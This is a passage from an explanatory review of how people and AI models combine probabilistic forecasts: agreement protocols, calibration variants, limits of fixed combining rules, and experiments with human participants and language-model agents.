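| 0 | 1 | wet | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | dry | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | wet | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | dry | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | wet | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | dry | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
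| 3 | 4 | wet | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At first, Alice's evidence doesn't help her predict rain, so she says 50% every day. When Bob also says 50%, she can rule out readings of 0 and 4. If the drift is 0, the reading must be 1, so she knows it will rain. If she still says 50%, Bob can rule out drifts of 0 and 3, and so on. The Brier score falls by 0.0625 with each reply, from 0.25 to 0.

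No formula that combines their first forecasts could do this. Alice's is always 50%, so the best formula can only repeat Bob's, which scores 0.1875. *Collaborative Prediction* proves more generally that, even when the best forecasts are linear, there may be no function of the two separate forecasts that matches the joint one.

The example also shows the danger of stopping at the first agreement. On six of the eight kinds of day, Bob's first reply matches Alice's 50%, and the protocol described earlier would have ended there. The new protocol continues for a fixed number of rounds even after the parties agree. Another reason to continue is that different days reach agreement in different rounds, and forecasts collected from different rounds may fail a test that each round's forecasts pass.

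Earlier work on Bayesians relied on a stronger assumption. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner showed in 2023 that agreement is as good as pooling the evidence if the two parties' evidence is "substitutes", meaning that each party's evidence is no more useful to someone who already has the other's than to someone who doesn't. Bob's reading violates this assumption because it improves the score by 0.0625 on its own but by 0.25 for someone who knows the drift. The weak-learning condition still covers this case because the best joint rule is a difference of two bounded numbers.

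For Bayesians who share a correct prior, *Collaborative Prediction* proves that the final forecast is nearly as accurate as the best bounded linear rule, whatever that prior is. The bound on the difference in accuracy shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−1/6), where *K* is the number of messages, so halving it takes 64 times as many messages. Ignoring constants, a bound of 0.1 takes a million messages. Like the earlier limits on agreement, this is a worst case, and Alice and Bob needed only five messages.

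The guarantee is also only as strong as the joint rules it uses for comparison. With the two lights, the best rule that adds one party's function to the other's predicts 50% every day. The farmer and the model match that rule, so the theorem holds but doesn't guarantee a useful prediction.

### Why probabilities carry more than recommendations

Suppose instead that it rains unless both lights are off. Both are off on 16 days in 100, and each of the other three combinations occurs on 28. When Alice's light is on, she is certain of rain. When it is off, the chance is 28 in 44, or 64%. Either way she recommends betting on rain, so Bob learns nothing from her recommendation. He always recommends rain too, and they win 84% of their bets. If Alice gave her probability, Bob could tell whether her light was on, and they would win every bet. The example is from Shi and colleagues, with numbers filled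 in.

Their main example, the chained-parity task, extends the problem over several messages. The earlier bet in which Alice and Bob agreed too soon was one case of it. Three signals, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, are each +1 or −1 at random. Alice sees the first and third, Bob sees the second, and the chance of rain is

0.5 + 0.20 *s*₁ + 0.15 *s*₁*s*₂ + 0.10 *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃.

Like one of the lights, Bob's signal is useless on its own, because its effect reverses when *s*₁ changes sign. Alice's third signal is useless until she knows Bob's. These are the forecasts when *s*₁ is +1. When *s*₁ is −1, each forecast is 100% minus the number shown.

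| *s*₂ | *s*₃ | Alice's first forecast | Bob's forecast | Alice's last forecast | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 70% | 85% | 95% | rain |
| +1 | −1 | 70% | 85% | 75% | rain |
| −1 | −1 | 70% | 55% | 65% | rain |
| −1 | +1 | 70% | 55% | 45% | dry |

If they exchange exact probabilities, Alice's last forecast equals the true chance given all three signals. Each message lowers the Brier score by the square of its weight, from 0.25 to 0.21, then to 0.1875 and then to 0.1775. If they exchange only bets, Bob bets on rain whether his forecast is 85% or 55%, so every later message repeats Alice's first bet. That bet is wrong in the last row and its mirror image, which together make up the quarter of cases counted earlier.

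The wrong bets lower the win rate less than this suggests, because they are nearly even. Alice and Bob would win 72.5% of their bets with probabilities and 70% without. In the simpler example, the win rate fell by 16 percentage points because the hidden evidence settled the outcome.

Chained parity also shows that a conversation can do better than the weak-learning guarantee. The best rule that adds a function of Alice's signals to a function of Bob's uses only *s*₁ and scores 0.21. The conversation reaches 0.1775 because Alice's first forecast reveals *s*₁, which makes Bob's signal useful. In the two-lights example, no first forecast revealed a signal in this way.

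The result depends on forecasts being precise enough to identify the signals behind them. In one version with many signals, the first signal has a weight of 0.25 and each later signal has half the weight of the one before. The tenth signal moves the forecast by only 0.05 percentage points, and no person states probabilities that finely. Small neural networks trained on a five-message version came close to the theoretical score when they exchanged probabilities, but stopped improving when they exchanged actions.

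### Combining two forecasts with a fixed rule

A hospital might prefer to skip the conversation and apply a formula to the doctor's probability and the model's. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction, such as rounding the average or following the most confident forecaster. They prove that any such rule can be less accurate than even the worst forecaster, unless it always follows the same forecaster (except possibly when another is completely certain).

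Rounding the average fails on this invented record of 34 days:

| Days | Weather | Human | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | dry | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | wet | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | wet | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | dry | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | wet | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | wet | 40% | 100% | 70% |

Both forecasters are calibrated. When the human says 80%, for instance, it rains on 12 days out of 15. If we round each forecast to "wet" or "dry", each forecaster is right on 29 days. The average of the two forecasts is always above 50%, so it rounds to "wet" every day and is right on only 28.

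The proof builds such a record for any rule that sometimes overrules each forecaster. In the first three rows, the average overrules the model on five days, and the model is right on three of them. The average does no better than the human in these rows because their predictions are the same every day. In the last three rows, the human and the model swap roles. Over all six rows, the average does worse than both the human and the model.

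The theorem depends on judging yes-or-no predictions by the share that are correct. Under the Brier score, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, because the squared error of an average never exceeds the average of the squared errors. It does not always beat the better forecaster, though, as the example of the pressure and wind forecasters shows. On the same 34 days, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.081 but makes the yes-or-no predictions worse.

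The exception for certainty suggests a modest form of teamwork, in which one party decides and the other intervenes only when certain. A 95% forecast isn't enough to justify intervening, since such forecasts may be far from calibrated when the other party disagrees. In the table, the human's 80% forecasts are right on 12 of 15 days but wrong whenever the model forecasts 40%.

Anyone who had kept this record would notice that, and could learn to predict "dry" for the combination of 80% and 40%, which would be right on all 34 days. Peng and colleagues identify such learning as one way around their theorem. Another is for the errors to be independent, as in a jury whose members err independently and are each right more often than not. A doctor and a model that read the same chart probably make some of the same errors.

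### When the human gives only an answer

Learning from the joint record doesn't help if the human's message leaves out the necessary information. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study methods that combine a model's probabilities with a single answer from a person, such as "rain". They assume that the person has calibrated beliefs but gives an answer drawn at random from them, so someone who believes rain is 80% likely says "rain" 80% of the time.

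Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% on 100 days and 20% on another 100, it rains at those rates, and the model has nothing to add. She says only "rain" or "dry", and she says "rain" on 80 of the first 100 days and 20 of the second. It rains on 64 + 4 = 68 of the 100 days when she says "rain", so the best combined forecast is 68% after "rain" and 32% after "dry". These forecasts are calibrated overall, but on the days when she believes 80%, they are 12 points too low after "rain" and 48 points too low after "dry". Their Brier score is 0.218, compared with 0.16 if she had stated her probability.

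Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, even the best combination keeps the model's calibration but loses the human's, unless her answers or the model's forecasts already reveal which group of days she has in mind. In their simulations, the calibration error within the human's groups was 0.09 when the two parties' evidence overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent, while the error within the model's groups was zero. Real people may answer less randomly. If she always gave the likelier answer, there would be no such loss in the example above, but her "rain" could still mean 60% or 90%.

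Another method, proposed by Kerrigan and colleagues in 2021, counts how often the person gives each answer for each true outcome, then uses Bayes' rule to update the model's probability. It assumes that the two parties' errors are unrelated once the outcome is known. Suppose the model correctly gives an 80% chance of rain, and a person who is right 80% of the time in either weather says "rain". The method multiplies the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 4, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if she used only evidence that the model had already fully taken into account, the method counts that evidence twice, and the correct probability is still 80%.

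Tests on photographs labelled by 145 people fit this explanation. The combined prediction was most accurate with a model whose own calibration error was 0.22, and at least three better calibrated versions gave worse results. In a test on skin lesions, however, the best calibrated model gave the best combined prediction. In that test, a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, while the model saw only the image.

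### Deciding who should predict

Delegation avoids the problem of combining predictions, because either the human or the model makes each prediction alone and keeps its own calibration. The difficulty is then in choosing between them. To make the fewest errors, the rule that chooses should pick the human whenever her chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rule does this only if it groups cases finely enough to separate those where the human does better from the rest.

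Hidden evidence can make this impossible. Suppose the model is right on 80% of days. The farmer can see the hills on 60% of days, and he is right 95% of the time on those days and 50% of the time in fog. If the rule has no information about fog at his farm, it can use only his overall accuracy of 77%, so it always chooses the model. Choosing the farmer only on clear days would raise the team's accuracy from 80% to 89%.

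If the farmer and the model converse, they don't need a separate rule for fog. The farmer repeats the model's forecast when he can't see the hills and changes it when he can, so the person with the evidence decides whether it matters.

Nalisnick and colleagues discuss making the model or the delegation rule multicalibrated for the human's groups, but they doubt this is a general solution, because a system that could identify those groups by itself would hardly need the human. Their objection is weaker when the system learns each case's group from the human's reply, as in a conversation, because it then depends on the human for every new case.

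### Which assumptions differ

The negative results about fixed rules and single answers don't conflict with the positive results about conversations, because the parties provide different information.

| Result | What the human provides | Replies | What the method knows about the parties together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, fixed rules | one calibrated probability | none | nothing |
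| Nalisnick and colleagues, combining | one answer | none | how answers and model forecasts relate to outcomes |
| Nalisnick and colleagues, delegation | one answer, if asked | none | how often she is right in cases that look alike to the rule |
| *Collaborative Prediction* | a probability in every round | many | past conversations and their outcomes |

The word "calibrated" also refers to different requirements. Peng and colleagues require each forecaster to be calibrated separately, and both forecasters in the 34-day record are. But if either repeated the same number after hearing the other's, it would fail a test of conversation calibration. If a model heard the human say 80% and still replied 40%, its record would show that it was wrong by 40 points every time.

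That record takes time to build. A hospital that has checked its doctor and its model only separately is in the situation Peng and colleagues describe, as is a conversation program on its first day. Until the hospital has enough cases with predictions from both, the only way to guarantee yes-or-no predictions at least as accurate as the worse party's is to let one party decide and let the other overrule it only when certain.

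## What happened when people and models exchanged probabilities

In most experiments with people, a participant answers a question, sees a model's answer and its confidence, and then keeps or changes her own answer. These experiments show whether people make good use of a model's probability, but they can't show whether the two would eventually agree, because the model doesn't reply.

### Exaggerated confidence

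Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people did better when the advice they received was overconfident. Participants answered two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the AI's position on the scale and could move their own. The "AI" advice was based on the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

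The advice was more accurate than the participants in all four tasks, but they changed their responses only about half the time. Their accuracy on paintings rose from 64% to 76%, when copying the advice would have given them 90%. Vodrahalli and his co-authors therefore fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose a new confidence scale. For the answer that the advice favours, the new scale gives

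new odds = *e*^*β* × (old odds)^*α*.

With *α* = *β* = 1, for example, 51% becomes 74% and 70% becomes 86%. The favoured answer stays the same.

They then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, exaggeration improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The p-value for the two countries together was 0.009.

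Exaggerating the advice probably helped because participants gave too little weight to a better-informed adviser, and the exaggeration moved them towards its view. In simulations, the gain fell from 3.1 points to 0.7 as the accuracy of the advice fell from 85% to 75%. The experiments did not include an adviser that knew less than the participants. Exaggerating such an adviser's confidence could easily do harm.

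Participants also never learned which of their answers were right. With feedback, they might have noticed that answers marked 86% were right only 70% of the time and started to discount them. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead people and say it is not suitable for practical use.

### Percentages and counts

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of which showed cancer. Everyone received advice from a neural network that was correct on 12 of the 15. Of the four groups, one saw the advice without a confidence level, one saw the network's raw confidence as a percentage, one saw its recalibrated confidence as a percentage, and one saw the recalibrated confidence as counts out of 100 similar images.

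If people use confidence sensibly, those who disagree with the network should switch to its answer more often when it is more confident. Only the group that saw counts did so. In the groups that saw raw or recalibrated percentages, switching had no detectable relationship to the network's confidence (p = 0.97 and 0.80, respectively). Nalisnick and colleagues cite the study as finding a benefit from confidence scores whether or not they were calibrated, but this measure showed no detectable benefit from either kind of percentage.

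Showing people the counts didn't protect them from bad advice. When participants started with the right answer and the network was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases with counts and 8 of 18 with no confidence shown. Chance could explain that difference. Across all groups, participants were right 53% of the time before the advice and 67% after it. The network alone was right 80% of the time.

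The reason the counts helped is unclear, because no group saw counts based on the raw confidence. The counts were also worded oddly. For a confidence of 72%, people were told that the network would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. But a network that gave each of 100 images a 72% chance of being benign would call all of them benign. The comparison between raw and recalibrated percentages was also weak, because each group had only about 12 people and recalibration lowered the average confidence only from 88% to 80%.

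The participants had some knowledge that the network lacked. They called 59% of the images cancer, mostly out of caution, but 74% of participants correctly said that one lesion the network had classified as cancer was benign.

### A model calibrated for the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a person who has information of her own and uses a model's confidence sensibly may still be unable to make the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Sensible use here means that if she or the model becomes more confident of rain, for example, she never becomes less willing to bet on it.

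Here is an invented record of 200 days on which a farmer bets on rain or no rain:

| | Model says 40% | Model says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer thinks rain is unlikely | 5 of 50 days wet | 40 of 50 days wet |
| Farmer thinks rain is likely | 35 of 50 days wet | 20 of 50 days wet |

The model is calibrated, since it rained on 40 of the 100 days when it forecast 40% and 60 of the 100 when it forecast 60%. But on the days when the farmer expected rain, it rained less often when the model's forecast was higher. The best policy, which wins 150 bets, is to bet on a dry day when the farmer expects rain and the model forecasts 60%, but no sensible farmer would do that. He can win at most 140 without breaking the rule above, by betting on rain unless he thinks it unlikely and the model forecasts 40%.

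Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model human-aligned if this reversal never happens. In symbols, if *h* is the person's confidence and *b* is the model's, then

P(rain | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(rain | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

One remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. The model would then give a probability of 10% or 80% when the farmer thinks rain is unlikely, and 70% or 40% when he thinks it is likely. He could win all 150 bets by betting on rain whenever the model's probability was above 50%. This calibration method is multicalibration with the farmer's confidence levels as the groups. If he states his confidence as a probability, it is also cross-calibration.

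Alignment by itself is a weaker condition, because it concerns only the order of the forecasts. A model whose forecasts are all 10 points too high can still be aligned. The scale that Vodrahalli and his co-authors used to exaggerate confidence and most standard recalibration methods preserve this order, so they cannot repair a misaligned model. This may be one reason recalibrated percentages helped no more than raw ones in the skin cancer study. It cannot explain why exaggeration helped, and that benefit must have come from how people responded to the numbers.

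The 2023 paper also compared four existing tasks and found that people made better decisions on those where the model's confidence was aligned with theirs. But the tasks can differ in many other ways, so a better test would vary the alignment within one task.

### A card game with adjustable alignment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game with help from an AI. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of these cards, gave their confidence that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. The game showed them the picked card after every round and paid a bonus for each point they earned.

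The AI was calibrated by design. For example, when it gave a probability of 8 in 13, half of the 65-card piles might have 50 red cards and the other half 30, for an average of 40, or 8 in 13.

The researchers changed the alignment by varying which 21 cards people saw. One group saw a random selection. For a second group, the selection was biased towards the AI's probability, so participants saw too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI suggested, and too many when it was less red. Among piles with the same AI probability, they therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. For a third group, the selection was biased away from the AI's probability, which exaggerated the difference between the pile and what the AI suggested.

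A fourth group saw the same misleading selections as the second, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probability separately for four levels of human confidence, using data from 302 other participants.

| Cards shown | Largest alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Leaning away from the AI | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Leaning towards the AI | 0.20 | 0.036 |
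| Leaning towards the AI, AI corrected | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The largest alignment error is the biggest drop in the frequency of red from one case to another in which neither the person's confidence nor the AI's was lower. Among the three groups with an uncorrected AI, the worst-aligned group had the lowest calibration error, so it would have ranked first on an ordinary calibration check.

Participants who did not first guess the pile's main colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to it in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one. Correcting the AI's probability had a much smaller effect, raising the share of good final guesses by about 2 percentage points whether or not people had started with the main colour. The evidence for this improvement was strong among people who had started with the main colour, but among the others the odds that there was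 any improvement were only 2.6 to 1.

The 15-point difference may arise because the AI can seldom correct the participant when the visible cards lean towards the AI's probability. In that case, both tend to make the same mistakes. The theory's limit doesn't explain the difference, because the best sensible strategy was almost equally accurate in every group. The corrected AI gives a cleaner test, since the cards followed the same rules and only the AI's number changed. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer bins or more data, but they have not shown one.

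### Learning when to trust the model

Alignment also makes it easier to learn from experience, according to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and a model uses 100 probabilities. Without alignment, she may have to learn the best action for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only one cut-off for each of her four levels, such as "when I'm doubtful, act only if the model's probability is above 70%".

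Regret here is the total payoff she loses while learning, compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Over *T* decisions, it grows at least as fast as √(400*T*) in the worst case without alignment, while a simple algorithm can keep it to about √(4*T* ln *T*) with alignment. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 632 and 166 for 1,000 decisions.

The researchers tested the algorithm on data from the card game and another study with human participants. An algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could learn faster than one that assumed nothing, even when alignment was imperfect, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. But a program did the learning, so we don't know whether people would find the cut-offs themselves. They would also need to see the outcome of every case, and the participants in the two older studies did not.

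### Two models with half a maze each

Shi and colleagues tested longer conversations by replacing the person with a second AI agent. Each maze was a 6 by 6 grid, with walls in about 30% of the cells and one correct path from the top left to the bottom right. Each agent saw the half of the cells that the other could not. They took turns for four rounds, sending either a proposed next move or a probability for each possible move. The last speaker's preferred move counted as the answer, and a maze counted as solved only if every move was right.

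The first agents were small neural networks trained on the task. Their success rose steadily over the four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. When the researchers distorted the probabilities by making them overconfident and pulling them towards the previous message, success fell from round to round. When overconfidence was the only distortion, a correction that used only the sender's own probabilities recovered much of the lost success. With both distortions, a correction that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of it. This supports conversation calibration over ordinary calibration, although the researchers had created the distortions themselves.

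The study also tested four language models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 30 mazes, with 10 runs of each. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better when the models wrote down their probabilities than when they exchanged moves. The other three did about the same or worse.

The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, taking the previous message into account. The next agent received the corrected probability. For all four models, this reduced the calibration error and at least doubled the mean success rate after four rounds, compared with using the raw probabilities.

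A modest improvement in the accuracy of each move may be enough to double the success rate. The shortest route across the grid has 10 moves, so an agent that gets each move right 80% of the time, independently, solves about 11% of such mazes (0.8¹⁰). At 86% per move, it solves 22%. Even with the correction, the language models did far worse than the small networks trained on mazes.

Some of the improvement came from the layout of the mazes. Every path ran from the top left to the bottom right, so 97% of the correct moves were down or right. The researchers therefore tested a naive rule that replaced a model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favoured up or left, and otherwise changed nothing. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the trained correction, so most of that model's gain may have had little to do with communicating uncertainty.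 For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the naive rule after several rounds.

Another way to get probabilities is to ask a model the same question ten times and count its answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, counting helped about as much as the correction. For GPT-5.4-nano, counting did no better than asking for probabilities once, and the resulting probabilities were very overconfident except when all ten answers agreed.

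Agents did worse when they sent each other more information. When each agent passed on its full response, including its reasoning, success was close to zero for both models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. Both are small models, and stronger ones might make better use of a long message, but the result shows that an agent can receive more information and be less able to use it.

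### Building a list of answers together

A person and a model can also work on a shared list of possible answers, such as diagnoses. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the model edits the person's list by removing some candidates and adding others. The user sets separate limits on how often the model may remove the correct answer and how often it may fail to add it when the person has missed it.

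The shortest lists that meet both limits use two cut-offs. In an invented example, the model might keep a diagnosis from the doctor's list if it gives that diagnosis a probability of at least 5%, but add a new one only if its probability is at least 30%. The method sets the cut-offs from past cases, so the model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

One test used photographs obscured by noise. The two labels that people chose most often included the correct one 80% of the time. The researchers set the method to keep 95% of the correct labels that people had found and to recover 70% of those they had missed. The final lists should then include the correct label in

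0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

of cases, which they did. The lists also became shorter, with an average of 1.49 labels instead of 2. The model alone needed 1.65 labels to do about as well.

A second test used synthetic patient records. Each cell gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis, followed by the average list length.

| Model | "Human" list alone | Combined list | Model alone |
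|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| GPT-5 | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
| GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The human list greatly shortened GPT-4o's lists but removed only 0.17 to 0.30 candidates on average from GPT-5's, so the human's contribution shrank as the model improved. However, the "human" lists came from a rule-based diagnostic system rather than a doctor, and the photograph labels came from an existing data set.

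*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* extends the method to conversations and reports a test with 50 people, who each completed 20 trials. In each trial, the participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. An AI that had analysed a noisy version of the picture replied with its own set of numbers. The participant looked again for half a second and revised the range, the AI replied once more, and the participant gave a final range.

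After each trial, the method loosens or tightens its cut-offs depending on whether the AI made an error, much like the online correction of temperature ranges described earlier. After *T* trials, the error rate exceeds its limit by at most (1 + *η*)/(*ηT*), where *η* is the step size. With *η* = 0.1, that is about 1 percentage point after 1,000 trials. However, the error rate is a share of all trials, so if people have the right answer half the time, a 5% limit allows the AI to leave out the right answer in 10% of those cases.

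Whether the AI included the right number had a large effect on people's answers. In the version with a 5% limit on the AI's omissions of the right number, participants whose initial range included that number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI had included it and 35.3% of the time when the AI had omitted it. In another version, participants whose initial range missed the right number added it in 35.8% of trials when the AI included it and 6.4% when the AI omitted it.

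Some of these differences may come from the pictures, since those that misled the AI were probably harder for people too. Comparing versions of the AI avoids this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to each version. Participants gave up right answers more often when the limit on omissions was 30% instead of 5%. They also recovered more missed answers when the AI had a stricter target for supplying them.

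### What a test of the full protocol would need

None of these experiments tests the full agreement protocol with people. The card game showed people the outcomes and, in one group, used a model calibrated for their confidence, but the model gave only one reply. The shape-counting study had a longer exchange, but it used candidate answers instead of probabilities. The maze study used corrected probabilities over four rounds, but it didn't involve people.

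A full test would be large but feasible. The researchers would need enough cases for every pair of human and model forecasts in each round. If each party used five probabilities, a standard error of about 5 percentage points for each pair would require 2,500 conversations spread evenly over the pairs, or 125 people with 20 cases each. If each party used ten probabilities, the test would require 500 people. Pooling participants would test them only as a group, because one person's overconfidence could cancel another's underconfidence.

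The test should also compare the final forecasts with those of the model alone, since the network in the skin cancer study did better than the people it advised.

A more accurate forecast may still change little in practice. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's post about calibration, a reader argues that researchers should test this by randomising who receives the predictions and comparing the resulting decisions. The reader cites a 2021 trial of a sepsis warning system by Tarabichi and colleagues, in which the median time before patients received antibiotics fell from 3 hours to 2.3 and survival improved very slightly. A trial of the agreement protocol could measure the same outcomes, but doctors would also have to send their own estimates back to the model.
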